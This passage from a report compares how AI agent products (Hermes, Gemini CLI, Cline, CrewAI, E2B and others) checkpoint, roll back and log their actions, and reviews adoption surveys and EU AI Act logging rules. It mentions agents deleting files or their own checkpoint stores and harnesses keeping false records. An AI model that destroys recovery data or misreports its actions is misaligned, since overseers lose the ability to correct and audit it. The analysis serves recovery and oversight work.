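Hermes is designed to avoid that problem. Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback* explains that Hermes stores a fingerprint of each file it writes with its editing tools. During a rollback, it skips any file that no longer matches its fingerprint, assuming the user has edited it. Hermes could therefore also skip a file that the agent itself later rewrote through the shell. The user can force a full restore, and Hermes saves the current state first so that the user can reverse the rollback.

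In Hermes, shell commands such as `rm`, `mv` and `git reset` trigger a checkpoint, but running a Python script does not. If such a script deleted files, the latest checkpoint might date from well before the damage or might not exist.

Gemini CLI has two ways to undo changes. Google's *Checkpointing* describes the first, a snapshot of all project files that Gemini CLI takes when the user approves an edit. Restoring it returns the whole project to that state and offers to run the original edit again, which the user should decline if that edit caused the damage. The second, the `/rewind` command, reverts only changes made with the editing tools, according to Google's *Rewind*, so it would not recover files lost to a faulty move command in the shell.

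LangGraph and CrewAI are frameworks for building agents, and their checkpoints serve mainly to resume interrupted work. LangChain's *Checkpointers* explains that LangGraph saves the workflow's state at each step. Developers have to add this feature themselves unless they use LangChain's Agent Server, which turns it on automatically. CrewAI's checkpoints are also optional, and its *Checkpointing* page describes them as an early release. When enabled, they are saved after each finished task by default. If an automatic save fails, CrewAI logs the error and continues the run, so a developer who doesn't read the log may discover the missing checkpoint only when it's needed.

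The table adds E2B, the sandbox service, and compares what each product can restore.

| Product | On by default? | What a checkpoint contains | Can it undo shell commands? | Does it cover databases? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Yes | Files changed with its editing tools, and the conversation | No | No |
| Cline | Yes | All project files | Yes, within the project | Only a database stored as a project file |
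| Gemini CLI | No | All project files, and the conversation | Within the project, if an earlier edit created a checkpoint | Only a database stored as a project file |
| Hermes | No | Project files of up to 10 MB each | Within the project, if a checkpoint exists from before the command | Only a small database stored as a project file |
| LangGraph | No, except in Agent Server | Messages, intermediate results and pending steps | No | No |
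| CrewAI | No | Task progress, outputs and the agents' memory | No | No |
| E2B | No, the developer requests each snapshot | The sandbox's files, memory and running programs | Yes, within the sandbox | Only a database inside the sandbox |

Replit, whose users can also restore the production database, is an exception among agent products.

### How long checkpoints last and whether the agent could delete them

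Products that save checkpoints on the user's computer often put them in a folder that the user can write to. An agent with an unrestricted shell normally runs with the user's permissions, so it can write there too. Hermes has a command that erases its whole checkpoint store after asking for confirmation, but an agent told to free up disk space might delete the folder directly.

The table's answers about deletion follow from where each product stores its checkpoints. They assume that nothing else, such as a sandbox, restricts the agent.

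| Product | How long checkpoints last | Could the agent delete them? | Documentation as of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | The latest 100 in a session, for about 30 days after the last one | Not stated | September 22, 2026 |
| Cline | No default limit | Not stated | May 30, 2026 |
| Gemini CLI | Not stated | Yes, they are in the user's home folder | August 20, 2026 |
| Hermes | 20 per project and 500 MB in total, deleted after a week without activity | Yes, they are in the user's home folder | November 11, 2026 |
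| LangGraph | No default limit | Depends on the database the developer chooses | 2026, from Wu and colleagues |
| CrewAI | No limit unless the developer sets one | Yes, if they are in the default folder and the agent can write there | 2026, from Wu and colleagues |
| E2B | Until someone deletes them | Probably only with a credential for E2B | 2026, from Wu and colleagues |

Some of these limits are too short for damage that is discovered late. A Hermes user who returned to a project after two weeks might find that the automatic clean-up had deleted every checkpoint. Nous Research turned checkpoints off by default because most users never use them and the store grows large over time. That is reasonable for a convenience feature, but many users won't find out that checkpoints are off until they need one.

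Hermes also takes no checkpoints when the agent's shell runs in a container, an isolated environment on the same machine or in the cloud. Someone who uses a container to limit the damage an agent can do therefore cannot use checkpoints to roll back the agent's changes. Files inside the container need a separate backup.

Restoring a checkpoint can destroy evidence, as with Replit's rollback. Cline deletes later messages if the user chooses to restore the conversation, and GitHub warns that Copilot CLI removes all messages and tool calls after the chosen snapshot.

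### What is known about adoption

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed public survey of agent products, documents 30 widely used agents as of December 31, 2025. It has 45 fields for each agent, on matters such as monitoring, approval and safety testing. None of the fields covers backups, rollback or protection of logs against changes, so the index doesn't show how many organisations keep audit logs, backups that an agent can't delete, and a tested way to reverse an agent's actions.

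Several of their counts still bear on recovery:

| What the researchers found | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Detailed traces of actions, with visible reasoning | 10 |
| Summarised reasoning, without detailed traces of tool use | 6 |
| No usage monitoring, or only a notice when users reach a limit | 12 |
| A documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| No documented way to stop it, although it runs by itself | 4 |
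| A documented sandbox or virtual machine | 9 |

The detailed traces normally come from the harness, so they aren't independent evidence. For many of the business products, the researchers couldn't tell whether a customer can monitor individual runs.

The first step of a repair is to stop the agent. On some business platforms, a customer can only stop all of its agents at once or withdraw an agent entirely. Unless it withdrew the faulty agent, a shop with several agents on such a platform would have to halt them all or let the faulty one continue. Disabling that agent's own credential would avoid this choice.

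Staufer and colleagues used public information and did not test the products, so their counts reflect what companies disclose. A company may keep thorough internal logs without mentioning them. The researchers gave every developer four weeks to correct the entries, but only four sent substantive comments. The Index also leaves out tools that only write code, such as GitHub Copilot. Products in this market can change a lot in a year.

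In surveys of businesses, "rollback" can mean withdrawing an agent from use rather than reversing its actions. University of Georgia's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* reports on a survey by Sinch, a communications company, in which 74% of enterprises had rolled back or shut down an agent after deploying it. The share was higher, 81%, among organisations with mature governance. The article suggests that these organisations are better at noticing failures, which is plausible, but they may also be quicker to withdraw an agent for other reasons.

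In a survey that Wu and colleagues cite, 79% of respondents said they had reversed an agent's action, and 42% reported losing revenue because of agent failures. If these figures are representative, companies often need to undo what agents do. But the figures don't show whether people restored a snapshot, issued a refund or retyped the data. IDC's *The Audit Trail That Doesn’t Exist* (2026) states that most enterprises can't verify what their agents do, but this claim doesn't show what share of them keep a particular kind of log.

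There appears to be no public figure for how many organisations keep append-only logs of their agents' actions, store backups where their agents can't reach them, or practise reversing agents' changes. Individual companies have made improvements, such as Railway extending its deletion delay to API calls after the PocketOS incident, but these cases don't show how common such practices are.

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 435 works related to agents that keep information between sessions. It describes rollback as the rarest capability and found that researchers concentrate more on storing and retrieving information than on correcting or removing it. The review covers published research, so it doesn't show how many companies use rollback. Products such as Cline offer it, and a product can do so without being covered in a paper.

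### Recognising an agent in another service's log

When an agent acts on someone else's website, the best evidence may be that website's log. The log is much more useful if it identifies the agent's requests. Staufer and colleagues found that only seven of the 30 agents publish both a stable name for their web requests and the network addresses they use. Six send requests that look like they come from an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection.

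Suppose the shop's agent had placed orders on a supplier's website through such a browser. The supplier's log would show the orders, but it might not distinguish them from orders an employee placed the same afternoon with the same credential. The shop would have to match times and order contents against the harness's log, so it would again have to trust the harness.

ChatGPT Agent was the only one of the 30 that signed its web requests cryptographically. A website can check the signature against a public key from OpenAI to confirm that the request came from ChatGPT Agent. If the website stores the signature with the request, investigators can make the same check later. The signature identifies the product that sent the request, but investigators might still need the website's records to find out which customer's run it came from.

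### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act, a regulation passed in 2024, includes logging duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that companies use to screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Three articles matter here:

- Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime.
- Article 19 requires the provider, which develops the system or markets it under its own name, to keep the automatically generated logs under its control for at least six months.
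- Article 26(6) places the same minimum on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, for logs under its control.

Both retention duties allow for exceptions in other laws, particularly those on data protection.

The three articles concern logs that the system generates itself. None of them requires an independent record, a second writer, a hash chain or storage that the system can't alter. A harness's own log could therefore satisfy them if it recorded the right events. Dai and colleagues cite these articles as evidence that regulators increasingly require such records. But a harness can also store a false record for six months.

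When a business builds an agent on another company's platform, the records could also have gaps because each company controls only part of the system. The platform provider may hold the log of the model's calls, while the business holds the log of its database. If each keeps only its own log, investigators need both companies to cooperate before they can reconstruct a run.

The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026, and to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying both dates, to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The current text of the Act gives the dates that now apply. An agent that removes duplicate orders from a shop's database would probably not count as high-risk, so the shop is unlikely to have these duties.

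The 2026 Singapore Consensus is voluntary and describes itself as a scientific document rather than a policy one, so it can't require anyone to keep a log. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published it in July, following an international meeting on AI safety in May, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its executive summary endorses auditability but doesn't call for a record independent of the system. Its companion report on agents lists auditability among ten principles for managing risk, along with others such as least privilege, traceable identity and interruptibility.

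Bengio and colleagues also write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that companies need stronger incentives to adopt them. Companies seem to need stronger incentives to keep independent records too, since a working design exists but none of the audited frameworks keeps such records.
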